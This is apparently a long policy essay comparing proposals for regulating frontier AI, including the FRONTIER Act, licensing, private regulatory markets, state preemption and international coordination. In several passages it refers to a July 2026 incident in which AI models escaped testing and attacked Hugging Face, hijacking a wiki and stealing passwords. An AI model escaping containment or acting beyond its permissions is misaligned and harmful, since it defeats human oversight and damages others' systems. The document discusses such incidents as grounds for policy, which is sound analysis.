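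A common estimate for the number of training operations is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters, all in use for every token, would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶. A company can work this out before it starts training, which makes the rule easy to apply. The weakness is that better methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the line. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, and the sponsors' summary mentions a power to raise it but none to lower it.

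Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would require an independent audit before developers could release a covered model. Under the plan in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the audit would have to confirm that the model met safety standards written by experts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

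OpenAI's plan is weaker. It would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this would make the check only as strong as CAISI's staffing.

In *AI for the People* (2026), Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, calls for outside verification of advanced models and a strong federal regulator like those for nuclear power and aviation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is an independent body whose five members serve fixed, staggered terms and can't all come from one party. The aviation regulator is much less independent because it is part of the Department of Transportation. Khanna doesn't choose between these two structures. An independent commission should find it easier to resist a president who favours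 a particular company. Fixed terms offer limited protection, though, since President Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner in 2025.

The most far-reaching proposal is a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had written its rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor models throughout development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities.

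The bill would also ban superintelligence outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that the best current models already meet this definition, which would extend the ban from future systems to existing products. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

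A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would put an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and make developers share new models with the government before release. Grube (2026) reported in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* that they and Senator Andy Kim tried to force a vote on the bill in the autumn. Another Warner bill shows how early access could work. Under that bill, described in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would register their frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market. A risk board based at NIST would support the system.

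### The FRONTIER Act in detail

The FRONTIER Act sets out the most detailed procedure of these designs. An under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license private auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. Duties would grow with a company's size. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a verification organisation to assess their precautions continuously.

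If the law had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI would have had to report the escape as a loss of control. If its verification organisation had concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the organisation would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then have suspended the model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would have lasted up to 90 days, and the secretary could have renewed it only after a new finding. OpenAI could have demanded a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have had to justify the order.

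The power over internal use is important because it covers the testing stage, which European law may not. But the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Nobody has reported damage on that scale from the Hugging Face attack, so the secretary would have needed to show that the next escape could cause that much harm.

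*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text establishes the implementing office in a single line of the definitions, which lets the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary. In November, Trahan proposed revisions that would set up an Office of AI Security. Relying on private auditors is also risky, because developers would hire the organisations that judge them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* is much more favourable to the bill.

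Other proposals focus on emergencies. The outline of the SAFE AI Act combines federal supervision with emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)).

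| Design | Main power | Independence | Trigger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings digital agency | Approves and enforces codes of behaviour | Separate federal agency | An identified risk | Fines or other penalties, with no amount given |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Bars deployment by developers that don't comply with its programme | Programme inside the Energy Department | Training above 10²⁶ operations | $1 million a day |
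| Khanna's agency | Enforces limits, with outside verification | Open: he cites both nuclear and aviation regulation | Advanced models | Left open |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | Approves deployment and enforces a ban | Cabinet department with an expert advisory board | Plans to develop or deploy advanced AI | Forced closure of companies, up to 20 years in prison for individuals |
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act | Compels early access to models | Board at NIST, testing by the NSA | 21 days before a model goes on the market | At least $100,000 a day |
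| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Suspends dangerous models | Under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or an imminent catastrophic risk for suspension | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

Daily fines work well against a company that keeps breaking a rule, if they are large enough. A company with $20 billion of yearly revenue might simply pay $100,000 a day, which comes to $36.5 million a year, or about 0.2% of its revenue. It would not simply pay $10 million a day, which comes to $3.65 billion a year. Daily fines are weaker against short lapses. A four-day violation would cost the same company at most $4 million under the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty, compared with $600 million under the European maximum of 3% of revenue. Prosecutors could get a larger fine by showing that the faulty precautions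 behind the lapse had been in place for months.

### What the government does without an agency

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further step. The administration has been working mainly through existing security agencies under the June executive order.

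The agencies also use their classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An unsigned draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Developers can decline to take part. The order also gives no one the power to block a release, so a developer can release a model even after the government has found something alarming.

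It's also hard for outsiders to tell how the arrangement works. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* cites an official who confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by 3 August but gave no details of its contents. In September CBS reported that the framework was still hidden. Some secrecy makes sense, because a published list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train for them. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know who decides, on what grounds, and what happens after a bad result.

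Five Democratic senators complained in August about the administration's "haphazard" responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). Criticism from the administration's opponents is predictable, but theirs has merit and should also matter to people who dislike regulation. The government can pressure a company without any statute, through contracts, export rules or a phone call. A statute would at least define what the government may ask for and allow the company to appeal to a court. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

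### Federal law and the states

States have begun regulating advanced AI without waiting for Congress. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which aims to increase transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

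The dispute is about preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. President Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order in December 2025, after Congress had refused to. Khanna writes that the order authorises the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and tells federal regulators to withhold broadband funding from states that keep them. In a statement quoted by Maui Now, the White House argued that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. Schatz and other senators responded by introducing the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to repeal the order (Office of Sen. Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026)).

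An executive order can't repeal a state law, but can only make it costlier for the state to keep or direct the federal government to challenge it in court. Congress can override state laws, and the question is what it would offer in exchange.

There is a reasonable case for one national rule. A developer releases the same model in every state, so fifty sets of safety reports would cost a lot and add little. A national rule would also protect people in states that don't require these reports. Obernolte and Trahan make this point in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, writing that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough".

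Their first attempt was a draft called the Great American AI Act, published in June, which would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Steinhauser liked its focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning that states could no longer add stricter rules. The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the day it appeared, in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026).

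The FRONTIER Act of July is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk, but states would keep their laws on child safety, government purchasing and how businesses use AI. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal duties. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft.

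Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause targets, although the word "new" could suggest that existing state laws would survive. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the clause a bold bet, because the federal version might not survive review. It also notes that the July bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could still report a danger to the under secretary, but the bill wouldn't protect them from being fired for it. California's whistleblower rules might survive, since the clause doesn't mention whistleblowing.

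The Senate hasn't settled the question either. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators there were working in September on a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two days later, the coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate for minimum federal standards that states could exceed.

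Preemption is easiest to defend when it covers only what a federal agency actually regulates, which is the aim of the FRONTIER Act. The December 2025 order doesn't meet that standard, because it attacks state rules without putting any federal duty in their place. A law could also fall short if Congress overrode the states immediately but didn't give the new agency the staff to do their work. Congress could guard against this by delaying preemption until the federal rules are in force. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary 180 days to write its main rules, so the states would need to keep theirs only a little longer.

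## The case for a limited government role

Most of the bills in Congress would give a federal body some power over a frontier model before it harms anyone. Many people who oppose those bills still want the government to enforce existing law, fund research on AI's risks, and intervene when someone can show that a system is causing harm. They don't want companies to need official approval before releasing a model.

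Advocates of a limited government role usually give some mix of five reasons: regulators can't know enough to write good rules, law can't keep pace with the technology, agencies fall under the influence of companies or politicians, delay does more harm than it prevents, and existing law covers most of the harm. Each reason can stand without the others. For example, if delay does more harm than it prevents, licensing is a bad idea even with a brilliant and incorruptible regulator.

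### Clear problems and potential ones

Robin Hanson's exchange with the textbook co-author on Overcoming Bias shows that this position allows some regulation. The book recommends that we "regulate uses not technology" and address "clear, not potential, problems". Hanson endorses both recommendations, and thinks that attempts to anticipate problems go badly wrong too often. He accepts that the affected parties should negotiate technical standards together, but he worries about rules to protect customers, who rarely sit on the committee.

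The co-author is more cautious about waiting. The reply concedes that preventing a problem is sometimes much better than cleaning up after it, but adds that almost no internet service would have got permission if someone had first considered every possible downside. "Clear, not potential" is therefore a presumption that strong enough evidence of danger can overcome.

The two slogans are also separable, since someone can agree that governments should regulate uses and still want approval in advance. A rule that a self-driving car must pass a crash test before sale regulates a use, but it deals with a potential problem, as does certifying a new airliner. The case for a limited role depends mainly on the second slogan.

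*Rules for Robots*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes a procedure for regulation. Officials should first demonstrate that a problem exists, using more than a few isolated examples, then define the outcome they want, list the possible solutions and rank them. Yet the paper says that existential risks will probably need special and "potentially more aggressive" solutions. That's a large concession, because those are the risks for which people most want advance approval. The paper also predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which makes it much harder to call escapes from testing hypothetical.

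### What regulators can't know

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) is a detailed scholarly defence of less regulation. Dickinson takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek the knowledge objection that good rules depend on facts about particular times and places, which are scattered among many people and can't be collected by any legislature. AI changes so fast that lawmakers must guess where it is going and write the guess into law. Dickinson prefers to let courts develop the law gradually, one dispute at a time.

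He also sees a historical pattern in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. One of his examples is the elevator. In 1854 Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in New York by standing on a raised platform while an assistant cut the rope. People stayed nervous, and a department store that installed a passenger elevator in 1857 removed it because customers wouldn't use it. Courts handled early accidents under the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Legislatures later added detailed rules on ropes, brakes and operators.

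Elevators are an odd example for a defender of restraint. They spread through every large city despite the detailed rules, and people now trust them partly because inspectors check the brakes. Comic books suit the argument better. In 1954, under threat of government regulation, American publishers adopted a code that for decades restricted what comics could show, on weak evidence that comics caused crime. The history therefore supports restraint when the harm is doubtful, but less so when the physical danger is clear, as it is with elevators.

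*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) starts from the same ignorance but reaches a different conclusion. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, points out that a safety agency can buy a car and crash-test it. Engineers outside the carmaker understand the physics, and patents disclose many of the methods. Outsiders have no such help with frontier models, because few universities can afford to reproduce them and no established science predicts how a new one will behave.

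Outside testing has limits. A researcher can send a chatbot questions about self-harm and record its answers, but can't tell how often real users ask such questions or whether the company changed the model the next day. Expert opinion doesn't settle how dangerous AI is, either. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but Bengio and Hinton think AI could threaten humanity's existence, while LeCun thinks this is ridiculous.

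Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge applies to only some of what regulators don't know. It applies better to how millions of people will use a model than to how its developer tested it. This favours requiring developers to disclose their testing over setting detailed rules about use.

### Registers of models and agents

In 2023 Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national register of frontier models. A developer that wanted to deploy one would tell the government how many parameters the model had, how much computing power and data it had used, and where the data came from. It would also disclose its safety tests and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The model wouldn't have to pass any test. The government would keep the information confidential and could fine companies for leaving things out.

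Hadfield chose a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government knew almost nothing about models beyond that point, not because danger begins there. She expected the threshold to move as models improved.

Customers would do much of the enforcing. A business that bought AI services would have to check that the model was on the register, just as employers already have to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. A foreign developer that wanted American customers would have to register too. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. Their software might check the register every time it called the model.

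Supporters of a limited role could accept most of this. Registration requires no approval, and it would give officials evidence they now lack. The power to suspend is harder to accept, because an official could use it on a suspicion. Congress could require proof of harm before a suspension, but then the register would be less useful against a first catastrophe.

A register is also hard to enforce against models still in testing. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so it had no customers to check the register and no sales to suspend. Downloadable models are similarly difficult because a business can run its own copy without using anyone's service. Hadfield considered these models too small to reach her threshold, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

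Hadfield's second register would cover AI agents, to make lawsuits possible. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, once suggested testing an agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website. To succeed, the agent might have to sign supply contracts, set prices and hire people. A supplier that it cheated would need to know whom to sue. Companies already solve this problem by registering a name and an address for legal papers. She would require agents to carry a public identity that can be traced to an accountable person or business.

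Registering AI agents should appeal to anyone who wants courts to do most of the regulating, because a court can't enforce existing law against an unknown defendant. But registration works only for agents that need the cooperation of law-abiding businesses. An escaped agent that is stealing passwords has no reason to show its registration.

### The pacing problem

Even a well-informed regulator may be too slow. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany describes the lawmaker's dilemma: a law passed too early can discourage discovery, while one passed too late may find the harm well under way and a new set of billionaires ready to influence the rules. Dickinson adds ossification, in which the procedures for changing a rule become so burdensome that an agency leaves an outdated one in place. One remedy is to give AI rules an expiry date. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security,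 recommends this, though it also suggests that doing nothing may be best.

Courts also have a pacing problem, because an appeal court may take years to settle what the law requires. Dickinson would reply that the principle of reasonable care doesn't need updating. That may be right, but Congress could also write a general principle into law, such as a duty of care for developers, and let an agency enforce it. The pacing problem is therefore a strong objection to detailed technical rules but a fairly weak objection to having a regulator.

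China's experience suggests that governments can write detailed rules quickly. A 2024 Chinese technical standard for generative AI requires at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, cite the standard as clear guidance with still unknown effects on quality and cost. The Chinese rules also enforce political censorship, so fast rule-making isn't always desirable. A model could also meet the standard's refusal thresholds and still break out of a test environment.

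### How regulatory markets would work

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want to separate the slow part of regulation from the fast part. The government would set the outcome it wants and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of them and meet its requirements. The private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that failed to achieve the outcome.

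Hadfield and Clark's 2023 draft of *Regulatory Markets* uses self-driving cars as an example. A government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator could collect data from its clients' cars and use machine learning to spot risky driving, and another could invent a different method. Regulators could later adopt a better method without a change in the law.

The 2026 version applies the idea to biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, whose experts try to make a model do dangerous things. The red-teaming company's methods would have to justify high confidence that the model doesn't make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. A panel of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and tighten the standard as it learned more.

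Private regulation is a serious answer to both the knowledge objection and the pacing problem. Private regulators could pay market salaries and hire people who had built frontier models. Officials might supervise five or ten of these regulators instead of 1,000 companies. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the FRONTIER Act, which borrows part of the idea, is likely to make independent verification a field of its own.

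### What could go wrong with them

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares the private regulators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so the agencies had a reason to give generous ratings. An AI developer could likewise choose a lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark also mention the rating agencies, but say that nobody in government supervised them. Under their proposal, private regulators would face the threat of losing their licences.

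That threat works only if the government can tell good private regulators from bad ones. For car accidents it can, because accidents happen every day. Catastrophes are different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lax private regulator leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a strict one leaves 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% under the lax regulator, and 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% under the strict one.

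The government would most likely see a spotless record from both regulators, and the lax one would probably have more clients because its tests were cheaper. Officials would then have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, which is why the plan for biological weapons needs a panel of experts. Weil argues that a government with enough expertise to do this well would have much less reason to outsource the work.

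The market for private regulators may also be too small. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three developers couldn't support competing regulators, and that five or so might not do much better. With so few clients, a private regulator could be ruined by losing one, which would make it even harder for the regulator to fail a client's model.

A single compulsory body would at least stop companies from choosing their regulator. An article on Lawfare favours a model like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), a Cato Institute piece, warns that this arrangement tends to drift towards ordinary government control. In the 1930s the chairman of the securities regulator, William O. Douglas, described federal power over the stock exchanges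 as a loaded shotgun behind the door. Congress greatly expanded that power in 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps.

The US Constitution supports the same conclusion, because Congress can't simply hand coercive power to a private body. Expulsion from FINRA can put a broker out of business, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the government had reviewed the case. Frazier therefore proposes several specialised private evaluators, each overseen by an existing agency, and would leave fines and bans to the government. A developer with a dangerous model might answer to the cybersecurity agency for one risk and the health department for another, so CAISI would set common minimum standards.

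Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of electrical products, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers. A lack of past data needn't prevent this, since insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses. But Weil accepts that private insurance can't cover the largest disasters. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any insurer could pay. An insurer that would go bankrupt in either case has little more reason to guard against a $10 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one.

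Connecticut will provide some evidence on private verification. The state enacted a broad AI law in May 2026 (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, 2026). Under a pilot programme running from July 2027 to June 2030, it can approve up to five verification organisations (Connecticut General Assembly, bill analysis, 2026). A company could use its model's verification in its defence if someone sued over an injury or property damage, but not if the state sued. The state must evaluate the programme by the end of 2028. Eighteen months should be enough to show whether companies take part and what verification costs them, but it is too short to learn much about rare disasters.

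### Capture and politics

Regulatory capture happens when the companies that an agency regulates steer it to their own advantage. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people $2 a year and gives one company an extra $600 million. The company will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, but almost nobody will fight it to save $2 a year. Hadfield adds that agencies rely on industry for information, and that their staff often hope to work there later.

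A Cato Institute commentary argues that AI rules based on computing power favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. This is only partly right, because a high threshold exempts small developers altogether, giving a start-up with a modest model an advantage over Google. A newcomer bears the burden once it grows large enough to compete at the frontier, which is also when its models become dangerous enough to inspect.

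Without an agency, companies can still lobby Congress against any rule or negotiate voluntary promises with the White House. The risk of capture is a reason to design an agency carefully, with open records, limits on staff moving to industry, and a right for outsiders to challenge lenient decisions in court. Hadfield thinks private regulators might be harder to capture than officials because a corrupt firm could lose its whole business, but the example of the rating agencies makes that hard to accept without testing it first.

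Politicians can also misuse an agency. R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* warns that rules against biased AI would lead companies to distort their models' answers to suit whoever is in power, and that the pressure can reverse after an election. This risk is the best reason to keep an AI agency's mandate narrow. An official who can block a model only for helping with bioweapons has much less room for political favours than one who can block it for being "unfair". A narrow mandate wouldn't stop a determined president, but it would give a company grounds to challenge the agency in court.

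### What the nuclear regulator did to nuclear power

Opponents of licensing often cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in January 1975. Between 1978 and 2012 it didn't authorise the construction of any new power reactors. The popular account is that the regulator stopped nuclear power and that an AI regulator would do the same to AI.

The timing doesn't fit this story very well. American orders for reactors collapsed from 1974 onwards, before the new commission had done much. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth fell to about 3% after the 1973 oil shock, and utilities had ordered far more capacity than they needed. Interest rates also rose, which badly hurts projects that cost billions before they sell any electricity. Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors, but they also cancelled many coal plants, over which the nuclear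 regulator had no authority.

During the long gap in approvals, nobody applied to build a new reactor for almost three decades. Fear of the regulator may have been one reason. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, new safety rules forced companies to redesign half-built plants while they paid interest on the loans. Regulation clearly made nuclear power more expensive, but it is harder to tell whether cheaper regulation would have saved it.

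Events after 2012 suggest that easier licensing wouldn't have been enough to get more reactors built, because companies that already had permission still struggled with construction costs and weak demand. That year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and two of the same design at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The Vogtle reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned the project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Several other companies obtained licences but never started building, partly because natural gas had become cheap.

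The nuclear precedent therefore shows that a regulator can make a struggling industry's troubles much worse. AI companies are in a very different position, because demand is growing fast and they can sell their product as soon as they finish it. A moderately burdensome agency is unlikely to stop them, though it could slow them down.

Drug regulation gives better evidence on both sides. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in countries that had allowed it. But American patients also waited years longer than British ones for some beta blockers, which treat heart disease. Regulators have reason to be too slow, because the public sees the victims of a bad drug but rarely hears about people who died waiting for a good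 one. Congress reduced the delays in 1992 by letting the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Review times fell by roughly half over the decade, but the fees made the agency partly dependent on the industry's money.

Aviation regulators have made the opposite mistake of overseeing companies too lightly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing do much of the safety certification itself. Hadfield and Clark blame badly underfunded oversight, which government inspectors had criticised repeatedly before the crashes. Yet flying became very safe and very common under a system that requires advance approval, so such a requirement doesn't have to stop an industry from growing. The three cases differ most in how many skilled staff the regulators had and how much they trusted the companies.

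### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is worth more than the benefits it postpones. Suppose that a safety review delays a model by three months, that each month costs society $20 billion in lost benefits, and that the review lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. All of these numbers are invented. The delay costs 3 × $20 billion = $60 billion, so the review is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than

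$60 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points.

A review that cut the risk from 1% to 0.3% would pass this test, but one that cut it only to 0.5% would fail. If the risk started at 0.5%, no three-month review could pass, even if it eliminated the risk.

The answer moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Length of delay | Cost per month | Size of the loss | Reduction in risk needed |
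|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $20 billion | $10 trillion | 0.6 points |
| 1 month | $20 billion | $10 trillion | 0.2 points |
| 3 months | $2 billion | $10 trillion | 0.06 points |
| 3 months | $20 billion | $16 trillion | 0.375 points |
| 3 months | $375 billion | $10 trillion | 11.25 points |

A strong believer in AI's benefits might use the last row. The Cato Institute cites forecasts that AI will raise American GDP by 1% to 15% over a decade. With GDP at about $30 trillion, a 15% gain comes to $4.5 trillion a year, or $375 billion a month, while a 1% gain comes to $25 billion a month. The forecasts differ by a factor of 15, which weakens the commentary's contrast between tangible benefits and speculative fears.

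Even $25 billion is probably too high for a single model. People can keep using its predecessor while regulators review it, so the delay costs only the difference in value between the two. A rule that delayed every model from every company would cost much more, particularly if it slowed medical research. Some of the loss would be in lives, which are hard to measure in dollars. The catastrophe estimate has the same problem, and someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will find $10 trillion absurdly low.

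The reduction in risk is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on whether reviewers find problems and whether the developer fixes them. If a model waits three months only because officials are too busy to review it, the delay costs society $60 billion and makes the model no safer. The knowledge objection matters most here, because if regulators don't know what to look for, the reduction in risk is close to zero and almost any delay is too long.

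Cheaper measures need much less evidence to justify them. If registering a model cost $10 million in staff time and delayed nothing, it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the $10 trillion loss by more than one in a million. Someone can therefore consistently reject licensing as too expensive and accept a register. But paperwork can also be expensive. R Street Institute cites a pre-ChatGPT European estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act would usually add 5% to 15% to a company's AI spending. That is a serious cost for widely used business software, and it provides little protection against catastrophe.

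### Whether existing law is enough

In April 2023 four federal agencies, including the Justice Department and the FTC, declared that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices. Nine agencies made a broader declaration a year later. R Street concludes that laws on discrimination and consumer protection already cover the harms that supporters of new state laws fear. It compares punishing AI developers for their users' discrimination to punishing a library for what a bigot does after borrowing its books.

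The case for a limited role is mostly convincing for familiar harms, such as discrimination by hiring software or fraud with a fake voice. These cases need investigators more than new laws. The declarations provided no investigators, so a government that took the limited role seriously would have to spend more on enforcement.

The library comparison doesn't fit agents, which can act without a person misusing them, as the models did in the Hugging Face attack. The developer could still be liable for negligence under existing law, but a court would have to decide how carefully a company should seal a test environment, with very few comparable cases to guide it. American courts have long held that an entire industry's normal practice can be careless, so a judge could find that every frontier laboratory's precautions were too weak, though the ruling would come years after the attack.

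Weil would have courts act sooner by letting them award punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the catastrophe that the developer's practices nearly caused. If a court found that an escape had carried a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, the developer might owe $1 billion on top of the actual harm. Companies wouldn't need permission to release a model, but they would have a reason to fear even escapes that did little damage. However, the judge would have to quantify the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and supporters of a limited role think regulators can't make that kind of estimate.

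## The case for a worldwide agency

An American judge can order OpenAI to pay damages, but neither a judge nor an American agency can send inspectors into a data centre in China. People who want a worldwide AI agency start from this limit on national power. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some harms from advanced AI cross borders.
2. Companies and states that compete with one another take too little care over safety.
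3. Developers can escape national rules by moving.
4. So some of the work of regulating AI needs an international body.

The conclusion is fairly modest, since national regulators can keep checking hiring software and self-driving cars, and the argument does not specify what kind of worldwide body to build.

### Borders, competition and escape

Some harms from AI cross borders. The agents that hijacked a German wiki belonged to an American company. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) gives two larger dangers: attacks on the computer systems that almost everything else depends on, and lethal pathogens designed with AI's help. A country with excellent rules could suffer either because of a badly guarded model in another country.

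But online fraud crosses borders too, and countries deal with it through police cooperation, without a worldwide agency. The case for something stronger than cooperation depends on whether countries would neglect safety if each acted alone.

People inside the AI companies say that competition makes it hard to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. A month earlier, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, had called the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape". This testimony is useful, but it also gives the companies an excuse for racing. OpenAI's pause in September shows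 that a company can stop for a while on its own.

The claim about moving is the weakest of the three. Altman didn't carry out his 2023 threat to leave Europe, and a company that moved would still have to follow the AI Act if it sold in Europe. A developer could more easily escape rules on training and internal testing, because it has nothing to sell at that stage. It could train a model in a country without such rules, then bring the finished product to Europe or America. This gap matters because the July attack on Hugging Face came from testing.

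### A race between two states

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states must each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to race. If only one races, it gains $10 billion from getting ahead, and the other loses $20 billion from falling behind. Each state that races also adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the two states $500 billion each, which adds 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion to each state's expected losses.

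The table shows the results in billions of dollars, with State A's result first.

| | State B is careful | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is careful** | 0, 0 | −25, +5 |
| **State A races** | +5, −25 | −10, −10 |

If B is careful, A does better by racing, because it gains $5 billion instead of nothing. If B races, A still does better by racing, because it loses $10 billion instead of $25 billion. B faces the same payoffs, so in this prisoner's dilemma both states race and each loses $10 billion, although neither would have lost anything if both had been careful.

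The game changes if racing is more dangerous. Let *g* be the gain from getting ahead, *b* the larger loss from falling behind, and *c* the expected damage that each racing state does to itself and to the other. Then there are three cases:

- If *c* < *g*, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- If *g* < *c* < *b*, each state prefers to be careful as long as it trusts the other to be careful too.
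- If *c* > *b*, each state prefers to be careful whatever the other does.

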